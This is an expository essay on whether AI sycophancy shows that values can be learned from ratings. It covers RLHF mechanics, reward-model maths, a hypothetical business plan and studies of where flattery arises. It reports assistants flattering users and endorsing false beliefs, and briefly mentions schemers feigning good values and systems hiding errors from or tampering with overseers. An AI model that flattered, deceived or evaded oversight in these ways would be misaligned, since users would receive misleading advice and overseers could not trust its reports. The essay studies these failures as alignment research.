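# Does sycophancy show that AI can learn human values once it is given the right target?

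## Sycophancy and the dispute over what it shows about learning values

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to agree with, praise or validate a user when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. For example, an assistant may abandon a right answer because the user objects, or call a weak essay excellent because the user wrote it. In *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found the behaviour in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task. They define sycophancy somewhat more narrowly, as giving answers that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. But praise for a poor plan can be sycophantic even if every statement in it is true. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users.

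Value learning aims to have an AI system learn what people care about from evidence such as choices, ratings or statements, instead of from a hand-written objective. It is part of the wider field of value alignment, which Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes as the effort to align AI technologies with human ethical and societal standards. Researchers took up value learning because nobody can list in advance everything that matters to people, and a powerful system that pursued an incomplete list could do great harm. In Stuart Russell's "assistance games", a research programme that began in 2016, the machine treats a person's objective as unknown and infers it from what the person does.

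This project has always relied on flawed evidence, because people choose in haste, in ignorance, or out of habits they would rather not have. Li cites a study in which about half of the participants made choices that violated standard models of rational preference. A system that treats such choices as accurate evidence of people's values learns their mistakes along with their values.

Sycophancy appears to be one more case of this. Some people still find it encouraging. They argue that training produced the behavior raters rewarded, so it could produce better behavior if raters rewarded that instead. Others reply that the difficulty was always in working out what better behavior to reward. Knowing what the training does helps in judging between these views.

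### How training on ratings works

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues, and then to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes next. Sharma and colleagues say it aims to produce an assistant whose outputs people rate highly.

The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. A rater is anyone whose judgement of a model's answers goes into its training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, a second network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single number r, the answer's score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons:

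P(A over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88 per cent. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both leaves these chances unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. If seven in ten raters prefer A, the best-fitting lead for A is ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points.

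The developers then adjust the assistant so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting away from the model they started with. In the ideal solution, the odds that the assistant gives A instead of B are the starting odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose the assistant initially gives each answer half the time, and seven raters in ten prefer A. With β at 1, the trained assistant gives A 70 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With β at 0.5 it gives A 84 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.1, above 99.9 per cent. Training therefore "reproduces" what raters reward in the sense that the assistant gives the kind of answer they favour, but it may give that answer far more often than they favour it.

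The score is whatever number best accounts for the choices, and nothing in the formula refers to truth or to the user's interests. The same procedure applied to choices by better-informed people would produce different scores. Li describes variants that take their comparisons from another AI or train the assistant on the comparisons directly. These also start from a person's or an AI's judgement of which answer is better.

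### What fixes a target

The target is the judgement that a model is trained to reproduce. Choosing a target means choosing who judges, what they know, when they judge, and what question they answer. A hypothetical case shows how much these choices matter.

Ruth wants to leave a salaried job and sell bread by weekly subscription. She shows an assistant her business plan, which has a serious flaw because it assumes that no subscriber ever cancels. In answer A, the assistant calls the plan inspiring and offers to draft the launch announcement. In answer B, it points out the assumption, calculates that the business loses money if one subscriber in ten leaves each month, and suggests a trial with fifty households. Ruth prefers A and presses the thumbs-up button. Nine months later her subscribers have left, she has closed the business, and she wishes the assistant had given her B. Later still,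 she asks herself what she wants from an adviser. She decides that she would have resented anyone who talked her out of the business and that she learned a lot from trying, but she minds that she resigned without knowing the risk.

Ruth's thumbs-up is immediate approval, the judgement a rater makes on reading an answer, before knowing its consequences. Her regret is a hindsight rating, which a rater gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome of acting on the answer. Her later thoughts are closer to reflective endorsement, the judgement a person would stand by after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. Hindsight ratings can differ from reflective endorsement because outcomes depend partly on luck. If a newspaper article had happened to bring Ruth two hundred loyal customers, she would have favoured A in hindsight, although the advice would have been no better.

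Each of the four choices can change the verdict on its own. An accountant in Ruth's place would probably pick B at once. Ruth herself might pick B the same evening if the developers first showed her how often subscribers to such services cancel. Waiting nine months changed her mind. A different question might also change it, since people may answer "Which answer do you like?" and "Which answer would you want from an adviser you were paying?" differently. Rewording a question costs almost nothing, while an accountant charges by the hour. Waiting nine months delays training by that long and shows only what followed from the advice Ruth took, not what would have happened after B.

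### The argument from target choice

On the optimistic reading, sycophancy is accurate learning of a badly chosen target, so a better target would yield better values. This is the target-choice argument, and it has four premises:

1. Training reproduced what raters rewarded.
2. So the fault lay in what raters rewarded, not in the learning.
3. Developers can turn reflective endorsement into a training signal at the scale that training needs.
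4. A model trained on that signal would acquire it as reliably as earlier models acquired what raters rewarded.

In Ruth's case, the assistant gave answer A because people in her position choose A on the evening they write the plan. If their choices reflected their considered judgements, the assistant would give B, or an answer better than either.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and another explanation competes with it. *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, a course lecture from the RLHF Book, classes sycophancy as a failure of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a score after the score has stopped tracking what people want. If flattery arose because the reward model overrated it and the raters did not, the learning process would be partly at fault and premise 2 would not follow. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably drive the behaviour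 "in part", which leaves some room for both explanations.

The four-premise argument is a reconstruction, as no author seems to have published all the steps together. Most of the material comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, whose 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. The clearest support for premise 2 is in Belrose (2023), *AI pause will likely backfire*, which opposes a moratorium on AI research and counts RLHF among the successes of alignment work. Belrose argues that developers can read and alter every connection in a neural network, whereas parents and teachers have to shape a child's brain from outside, with crude rewards and examples. The developers' standard method, gradient descent, computes how to change each connection to improve performance on any criterion they specify.

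Belrose also argues from biology. The human reward system is simple enough for the genome to encode, yet it reliably gives people empathy for friends and an instinct to look after their children. Reward models are far more elaborate, so it should be easy to predict which values a training signal will produce. These are "the obvious values", the ones an anthropologist or psychologist would ascribe to the system after watching it in training.

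The rule fits sycophancy well, although the passage is not about it. Someone who watched an assistant praise one doubtful bread business after another would say that it values pleasing people. On this view, anyone should have expected sycophancy from the training signal, and a developer who wants candour has to reward it.

Premise 4 draws on a different part of their work. Some critics say that RLHF only makes a model play a nicer character, without leading it to internalise any goal. Belrose replied, in the discussion of the moratorium essay, that internalising a goal means continuing to pursue it in new situations. That makes it a question of how networks generalise, which researchers already know a fair amount about. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) later disputed a well-known argument for expecting "schemers", systems that feign good values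 during training while planning to pursue other ends. The argument starts from the claim that a schemer could have many different goals, while a well-meaning system could have only a narrow range. If Belrose and Pope are right, there is one less objection to premise 4, but the essay does not establish where a better training signal would come from.

Premise 3 has the least published support. Belrose thinks two methods look promising for very powerful systems. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. In the other method, models write critiques to help human judges. Either might improve on Ruth's thumbs-up. With critiques, for example, she might learn about cancellations before she chooses. But better-informed approval still falls short of reflective endorsement, and treating them as equivalent requires a further argument.

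### The restatement reply

Critics can accept premises 1 and 2 but deny premise 3, a response called the restatement reply. They say that obtaining the better target is the original hard problem of value learning, so the argument assumes what it had to show. Ruth gave her immediate approval with one click, but she reached her considered view only after a failed business and months of thought. Developers can learn little from that view about the next user, who has a different plan and more savings. To work out such views in advance, they would need an error model, which is an account of how people's observed judgements differ from what they value. Researchers had no satisfactory error model for value learning before RLHF, and discovering that networks fit ratings closely does not give them one.

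The nearest published statement comes from Sam Marks, who commented on Pope and Belrose's essay in the discussion under Byrnes (2023), *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Marks writes that it should not be difficult for AI systems to imitate human value judgements faithfully, including people's uncertainty about them. But he worries about the difference between what looks good to evaluators and what they actually want. If training systematically rewards the former over the latter, he argues, no built-in tendency of networks towards the right goals will correct the problem.

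Marks has in mind systems much more intelligent than any human, which might hide subtle errors from their overseers or tamper with the sensors that overseers rely on. Ruth's problem is more ordinary, since an accountant would have spotted the flaw in minutes. Marks also doesn't claim that getting a good signal is as hard as all of value learning. The full restatement reply is therefore also a reconstruction.

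Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, argues in the post that the reward model in RLHF approximates the preferences of adults, not the innate drives on which the biological comparison rests. It approximates an adult's sense of humour, for example, rather than the machinery in the hypothalamus that may underlie laughter. He adds that he might even agree that it captures adult preferences well, if someone argued for that directly. A defender of the restatement reply can concede Byrnes's point without weakening the reply, because Ruth was expressing an adult preference of this kind when she read the answers and chose A.

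Li reaches a similar conclusion on philosophical grounds. A preference may rest on misinformation, may have adapted to constrained circumstances, or may be a passing wish, so satisfying it need not serve the values behind it. Li proposes that practitioners find and elicit the norms that suit each setting, with the people affected taking part, but warns that the quality of the result could come to depend on the social infrastructure available for this process. The main work in Li's programme is therefore elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting people's judgements into a form that training can use, whereas the target-choice argument covers it in one premise.

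Other objections target premise 4. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a short, unimpressed response to Pope and Belrose, accepts that an AI will easily predict what people wanted, but expects it to care about things that match people's wishes only in the narrow conditions of training. It cites evolution as a precedent, since people invented birth control even though selection favoured their ancestors for having children. Belrose considers this analogy debunked.

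Marks gives a version of the argument that doesn't rely on evolution. If "someone pressed the thumbs-up button" and "the person was happy" always coincide during training, the model could come to value either one, and the two are about equally simple for a system that knows enough about the world. Belrose's rule about obvious values gives no clear answer, because someone observing the training would see the same behaviour in both cases. Using people's considered judgements as a better target doesn't remove the difficulty, because those judgements also have to reach the model through some feedback signal.

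Part of the dispute arises because "Can values be learned?" has two meanings. It may ask whether a learner can fit a signal that somebody supplies, or whether anybody can supply the right signal. Imagine that a developer receives a hundred thousand judgements like Ruth's last one, all guaranteed genuine. The first question is whether a model trained on them would advise people well, and the second is where the judgements came from. Sycophancy gives no reason for optimism about the second, because the signal that was easiest to collect turned out to be a poor one. Someone who proves that models fit ratings closely, and concludes that values can be learned, has switched from the first meaning to the second.

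Specialists make a related distinction between outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting a system to adopt it. Belrose calls this distinction false. But the two meanings remain distinct, because even if a network always ends up with the values it displays in training, someone still has to work out what to reward.

How well a model fits one signal is also weak evidence of how well it would fit another. Immediate approval depends largely on features of the answer's text, such as warmth, confidence and agreement, and the reward model receives that text as input. Ruth's considered judgement depended on cancellation rates, her savings and how she bears disappointment. A reward model can predict such a judgement only to the extent that it can infer these things from the request, the answer and its general knowledge of the world. Premise 4 therefore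 needs evidence other than success with flattery.

### What would count as a rescue

Despite the reply, the target-choice argument still supports value learning if the remaining problem, getting reflective endorsement into a training signal, is easier than the original one, or if people can solve it in parts that are useful by themselves. If it is as hard as the original problem, the argument only restates that problem.

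The problem has arguably shrunk. Earlier researchers had to plan for a machine with no prior grasp of human concerns, whereas a language model has already absorbed a great deal of what people have written about advice, regret and small businesses. Some of the better judgement is also easy to obtain. Most people recognise gross flattery when it is directed at somebody else, and nobody needs a theory of reflection to tell Ruth how often subscribers cancel. Evidence that better judgements can fix sycophancy would be that training on moderately better ones, at a price developers could pay, makes assistants less sycophantic on requests that nobody had judged. The training would also have to avoid creating a new fault of similar size, such as finding something to criticise in every plan.

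On the other hand, the part that is easy to correct may consist only of mistakes that everyone already recognises, such as the plan's failure to account for cancellations. Whether a good adviser should have discouraged Ruth at all is a different kind of question, because she might answer it one way after talking with her sister and another way after talking with her bank. If considered judgements vary with the procedure that produces them, and picking the right procedure requires already knowing what people value, the original problem remains. It would also remain if models simply learned to please more careful judges, or if the rating time required grew too fast. A hundred thousand comparisons take raters about 3,300 hours at two minutes each, but 200,000 hours at two hours each.

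Pope and Belrose answer the worry about scale by proposing that AI do much of the work. They write, in a passage Ryan Greenblatt quotes in the same discussion, that "each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next generation". Greenblatt accepts this inference if each generation secures a fairly strong form of alignment in its successor. He argues that it does not clearly hold if people only get useful work out of each generation while preventing catastrophe. Marks asks for a concrete proposal and an argument that it would work. The same demand applies to premise 3, because an assistant that learned from immediate approval to flatter Ruth about her plan might also flatter her while helping her reflect on it.

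Rescue and restatement could each be right about some judgements. Developers might find out what people would endorse about arithmetic, medicine or the soundness of a bread business long before they could do the same for ambition or risk. An assistant that reliably told Ruth about the cancellations would have been worth having, even if nobody knew how to settle whether it should also have told her to keep her job.

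## Whether sycophantic models learned what raters prefer

Premise 1 of the target-choice argument is that training reproduced what raters rewarded. For this to explain sycophancy, raters must have favoured flattering answers, reward models must have learned that preference, and training to maximise the reward must have made assistants more flattering. Premise 2 is that the fault lay in the preference, not in the learning process. Researchers have examined all three steps, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

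### The first studies of preference data

The case for premise 1 began with *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*. After testing five assistants for sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 of these pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the crowdworkers' choices it had not been fitted to, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

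All else equal, raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and matching those beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted their choice. But the effect was small, as no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

The researchers also examined the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant released in 2023. They collected 266 misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer endorsing each one with answers that corrected it. The endorsement scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also tended to choose the explained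 correction, and they became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, so their errors look more like ignorance than a preference for flattery, and better-informed raters would presumably make fewer of them.

Optimising for the reward model's scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback towards what users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. But when Sharma and colleagues sampled up to 32 answers from an earlier model and kept the one with the highest score, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often as the number of samples increased. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so they inferred that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. They added that reinforcement learning should have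 removed the sycophancy if the reward model had strongly penalised it, but the sycophancy remained.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

A rater preference of a few percentage points seems too small to explain assistants that flatter most of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically how it could. They consider requests in which the user holds a false belief, so that an answer either agrees (A = 1) or corrects (A = 0). In the ideal solution to RLHF given earlier, training weights each answer by e^(r/β), where r is its score. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the drift penalty's weight.) They prove that

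change in agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average both run over the answers that the starting model would give. Agreement rises exactly when the agreeing answers among these tend to carry larger weights e^(r/β) than the correcting ones.

If β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, agreement rises when agreeing answers have a higher average score than correcting answers. This is the mean-gap condition. It can mislead when β is small, because the exponential then gives most of the weight to the highest scores. A few agreeing answers with exceptional scores can outweigh a higher average for corrections.

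If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model fits them perfectly, the mean gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. This average can be negative even when a majority of raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose raters lean 55 to 45 towards agreement in nine pairs and 95 to 5 towards correction in a tenth. The nine contribute 0.20 each and the tenth −2.94, so the average is about −0.11 and gentle training would reduce agreement.

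In the simplest case, raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 per cent of the time in every pair, all agreeing answers share one score, and all correcting answers share another. The gap between the scores is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. A model that starts by agreeing with false beliefs 30 per cent of the time has odds of agreeing of 30/70, or 0.43. With β at 0.1, training multiplies these odds by e^(gap/β) = e^2, or about 7.4, which gives odds of 3.2 and an agreement rate of 76 per cent. The table shows the result for other values of β, and for raters who prefer the correcting answer 55 per cent of the time.

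| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 for agreement | 34% | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 55 to 45 for correction | 26% | 22% | 5% | 1% |

The reward model in this example matches the raters' preferences exactly, yet the assistant endorses false beliefs three times out of four for people who were nearly indifferent. This differs from the over-optimisation the RLHF Book describes, because here the score is accurate and the excess sycophancy comes from optimising it so strongly.

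If 55 people in 100 want agreement and 45 want correction, an assistant that always agrees satisfies 55 of them, while one that agrees with a random 55 per cent of users satisfies only about 50 or 51. An assistant built to win approval should therefore always agree. But value learning also needs to capture how much people care about something and how many disagree with the majority, and the assistant's behaviour shows neither.

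The second row of the table supports the target-choice argument. If the mechanism works in practice as it does on paper, developers only need raters who lean slightly the right way on average, because training will magnify that lean. But training would also magnify small faults in those raters' judgements, such as a mild preference for finding something to criticise.

The starting model also matters. Training of this kind reweights answers the model already gives, so a model that agreed with false beliefs only 1 per cent of the time would reach just 7 per cent with β at 0.1.

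Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty is β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over agreeing and correcting answers, respectively. In the example, the penalty is 0.2, which returns the agreement rate to 30 per cent. They prove that, of all trained models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the model trained with this penalty is closest to the one ordinary RLHF would produce.

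They did not test the correction, although they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply the correction, developers need a reliable way to detect agreement, including implicit agreement, and they need to know which beliefs are false. They can know this for arithmetic, but for a plan such as Ruth's they would already need the judgement that the ratings were supposed to supply.

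Their experiments support part of the mechanism. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger samples increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, so the gap in scores predicted which way behaviour shifted. The experiments don't show that raters caused the gap, since no raters judged these answers.

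### Sycophancy before any ratings

Something must also account for the 30 per cent in the example. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models whose developers had released the intermediate versions: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

They used three tests. SycEval counts how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question when the user pushes back. In a set of opinion questions by Perez and colleagues, users describe themselves and their views before asking for the model's view, and a score of 50 per cent would mean no leaning either way. The third test, from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), scores replies to personal problems on whether they validate the user, avoid clear guidance or accept the user's framing.

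| Test | Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
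| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the model's score after supervised fine-tuning was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Three of the four increases were in OLMo 3. Its largest later increase, 11.7 points on the opinion questions, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards automatically checkable answers, so raters' tastes don't obviously explain it.

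These figures don't fully rule out raters' preferences as a cause of sycophancy. A sizeable part of the supervised fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models, which had themselves undergone preference training. If a commercial model learned to flatter because raters liked flattery, and a small model then learned to imitate its answers, raters' approval shaped the small model indirectly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot measure this influence, because the commercial models' makers keep their training details private.

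One set of their figures fits this explanation. People answering open-ended requests for advice validated the asker's feelings in 19 per cent of cases. The three models did so in 37 to 47 per cent of their coherent replies before fine-tuning, and in 65 to 84 per cent of replies after supervised fine-tuning. Imitating ordinary human advice should have pulled the rate down towards 19 per cent. The example answers used in fine-tuning were presumably much more validating than ordinary advice, either because another assistant wrote them or because people wrote them in the style expected of an assistant.

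Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity in each model that distinguishes agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, and measured how strongly the training data evoked it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and from preference training evoked it to a similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. Within the preference data, the chosen answers evoked it more than the rejected ones in all three model families, which fits the small bias that Sharma and colleagues found. However, the measure is indirect. Artificially strengthening the pattern made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 much more sycophantic in free-form answers but had almost no effect on OLMo 3.

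Preference data can favour flattery, yet training on it often fails to make models more flattering. In some cases there was little room for an increase. SmolLM3, for example, already scored 92 per cent on the opinion questions. The data also rewarded other qualities, such as truthfulness, that can work against agreement. The training method may matter too, because the developers of these three models trained them directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Shapira and colleagues tested a model that had been trained by reinforcement learning with a reward model, and found it more sycophantic than its supervised predecessor.

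We should also be cautious because all three models are far smaller than the assistants most people use. Another reason is that developers sometimes have AI judges choose between answers, and in that case a flat result for preference training would be little evidence of what people prefer.

### Which raters favour agreement

Premise 1 also depends on how much human raters favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, studied three datasets of human choices. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. The researchers then calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

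The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (the dataset Sharma and colleagues used), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three. Excluding ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. The 55 to 45 preference in the example above is therefore realistic, although these figures do not account for other differences between the answers.

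Cheng and colleagues found a similarly weak preference with their own measures. Across 1,445 advice requests from other preference datasets, 38 per cent of preferred answers validated the user, compared with 33 per cent of rejected ones. Preferred answers also avoided direct guidance slightly more often, by 58 to 54 per cent. They were no more likely to accept the user's framing, yet the 11 assistants in the study did so for 88 per cent of open-ended advice requests, compared with 60 per cent for people. Accepting the user's framing was also common in Yang and colleagues' three models before any fine-tuning. These results therefore don't show that this widespread form of sycophancy came from raters' preferences.

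Much of the preference for agreement is also reasonable, because users are often right. When the user made a valid factual claim, the margin was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement is generally rewarded. In that case, raters would have rewarded the right answers, but the model would have generalized too broadly. That would be a fault in the learning, so it would count against premise 2. They did not train any models on these datasets, so this remains a hypothesis.

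The datasets differ most on moral claims that the grader judged invalid, such as a user's unfounded insistence that they behaved well in a quarrel. On these claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own requests, as Ruth did when she pressed the thumbs-up button. HH-RLHF crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries for a project on diverse values, which may have encouraged them to consider more than their own satisfaction.

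On this evidence, changing who judges and what they are asked could remove much of the reward for bad moral advice, or even reverse it. The pattern also fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people who judge replies to their own requests will reward agreement more than independent raters do. They suggest this is partly because raters favour answers that match their own beliefs, including mistaken ones. But the overall margin was larger in HH-RLHF, where raters only imagined being the user, which doesn't fit the conjecture.

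The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the raters or the question, because the datasets also contain different requests and answers. In Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come from different models, which may make differences in tone larger. Community Alignment offers four answers, and its much higher share of ties suggests that they differed less in agreeableness. The figures for particular kinds of claim may rest on little more than 100 cases, which would leave the Chatbot Arena margin uncertain by about 13 points either way. That uncertainty is probably too small to explain the difference between the datasets, but large enough to make its exact size doubtful. A cleaner test would show the same pairs of answers to different groups of raters, assign the question at random, and train a model on each set of choices.

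Sycophancy can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user before a request raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

### What remains of the first two premises

A weak form of premise 1 holds. Raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, sometimes even when the user is wrong, and reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with false beliefs on a substantial minority of questions. Optimizing harder for those scores makes answers to those questions more sycophantic. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 may be an example, since Shapira and colleagues cite reports that such episodes came from giving short-term preference signals too much weight. But premise 1 does not explain most of the sycophancy in the three models whose training researchers could follow from start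 to finish, unless raters influenced those models through the answers they imitated. Whether it explains most of the sycophancy in commercial assistants is still unknown.

Premise 2 needs a broader account of where the fault lies. The answers used for supervised fine-tuning are also a target, because somebody chose them, and a defender of the argument can reply that developers should choose better ones. Developers also choose β, and a higher value would have kept training from turning a slight preference into a strong one. Pre-training is harder to fit into the premise, because the model learns to continue text that people wrote for other purposes, and nobody judges its answers. If a habit such as accepting the user's framing begins in pre-training, the model did not get it by accurately learning what raters approved.

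When a model already flattered people before it was trained on any ratings, its sycophancy is much weaker evidence for the optimistic reading, which holds that models learn whatever raters reward. Critics of human ratings also lose some of their evidence, because the same finding makes sycophancy a poorer example of how badly ratings can mislead.

Better judgements may still remove a fault that ratings did not cause. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer validated the user only where human respondents had done so. Before this training, the model validated people asking for advice 59 percentage points more often than human respondents did, and afterwards 12 points less often. When they used the same method to make the model accept the user's framing less often, it still did so about 30 points more often than human respondents.

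## What it means to endorse something on reflection

Premise 3 of the target-choice argument is that developers can turn reflective endorsement into a training signal. An exact definition of reflective endorsement shows how much that asks of them:

A person reflectively endorses answer A over answer B, for a given purpose, if she would prefer A after learning the facts F and thinking the matter through by procedure R, and would still prefer it after more reflection of the same kind.

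This can be true of her even if the reflection never happens, just as a glass can be fragile without breaking. But applying the definition requires specifying F and R. For judging advice, F should cover what somebody could have found out when the person asked, such as Ruth's cancellation rates. It should not include the newspaper article that might have brought her two hundred customers, because no adviser could have foreseen it. R covers how long she thinks, whom she talks to and in what order, and is much harder to specify.

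### What it is easily confused with

In economics, a person's revealed preference is what her choices show she wants. Ruth revealed a preference for the flattering answer A when she pressed the thumbs-up button. A stated preference is what she says she wants when asked, as if Ruth had ticked a box requesting blunt criticism while setting up the assistant a month earlier. Hindsight satisfaction is her pleasure or regret at how things turned out.

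A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made the idea central to his account of persons in a 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". One of his examples is an addict who craves a drug but wants not to be moved by the craving. Ruth might enjoy praise but wish she needed it less. Such a wish can be as hasty or ill-informed as any other. For example, a man may wish he wanted to be a lawyer only because he doesn't know what the work involves.

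| Notion | What Ruth does or feels | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | Presses the thumbs-up button | A |
| Stated preference | Ticked a box asking for blunt criticism | B |
| Hindsight satisfaction | Regrets the advice after the business closes | B, but A if luck had saved the business |
| Second-order desire | Wishes she needed praise less | B |
| Reflective endorsement | Minds that she resigned without knowing the risk | B, if it leaves the decision to her |

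Four of the five favour B, but two of them would do so even if B were wrong. If the plan had been sound and B had rested on a miscalculation, Ruth's ticked box and her wish to need less praise would still have favoured B, even though, once she learned the facts, she would have preferred an answer that told her the plan was good.

### Correcting beliefs and correcting values

Reflection can change Ruth's verdict by correcting a belief, as when she learns that the plan will fail, or by correcting a value, as when she decides that she wants candour more than comfort from an adviser.

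Suppose she scores an answer by multiplying her chance of ending up with a working business by 10, then adding 1 point if the answer is pleasant and 0.5 if it is candid. On the evening she writes the plan, she thinks her chance is 80 per cent whichever answer she gets. The pleasant answer A scores 8 + 1 = 9 and the candid answer B scores 8 + 0.5 = 8.5, so she picks A.

Then she learns how often subscribers cancel. She now puts her chance at 10 per cent if she follows A and 50 per cent if she follows B, so A scores 2 and B scores 5.5. What she cares about has not changed. Suppose instead that the 80 per cent was right, but she decides on reflection that candour is worth 2 points to her. B now scores 10 and A still scores 9. She has again switched from A to B, this time without learning any new facts. An observer who saw only the switch could not tell which correction she had made, which makes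 it hard to infer people's values from choices that may be mistaken.

Other people can often correct Ruth's beliefs for her. An accountant can look up cancellation rates without knowing much about her, and a second accountant can check the work. People with the same aim and evidence should also reach roughly the same conclusion, but nobody can look up how much candour should matter to Ruth.

The two corrections sometimes overlap. Interviews with bankrupt bakers might teach Ruth the cancellation rates and also make her dread failure more. Or she might want candour only because she believes candid advisers save people money, in which case her apparent value is a belief about means. We could test this by asking whether she would still want candour if it made no difference to how businesses fared.

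### Railton's informed adviser

Philosophers' most detailed accounts of idealised judgement are about what is good for a person. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which reprints his 1986 essay "Moral Realism", Railton (2003) starts by noting that people's wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought. He imagines turning a person, A, into A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and never makes mistakes in choosing means to an end. A+ also knows every fact about A's body, mind, circumstances and history, and the laws of nature that bear on them. Roughly, something is good for A if A+ would want A to want it.

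It matters that A+ judges on A's behalf. A fully informed Ruth doesn't need advice about cancellations because she already knows the figures, but she would still want the actual Ruth to hear them.

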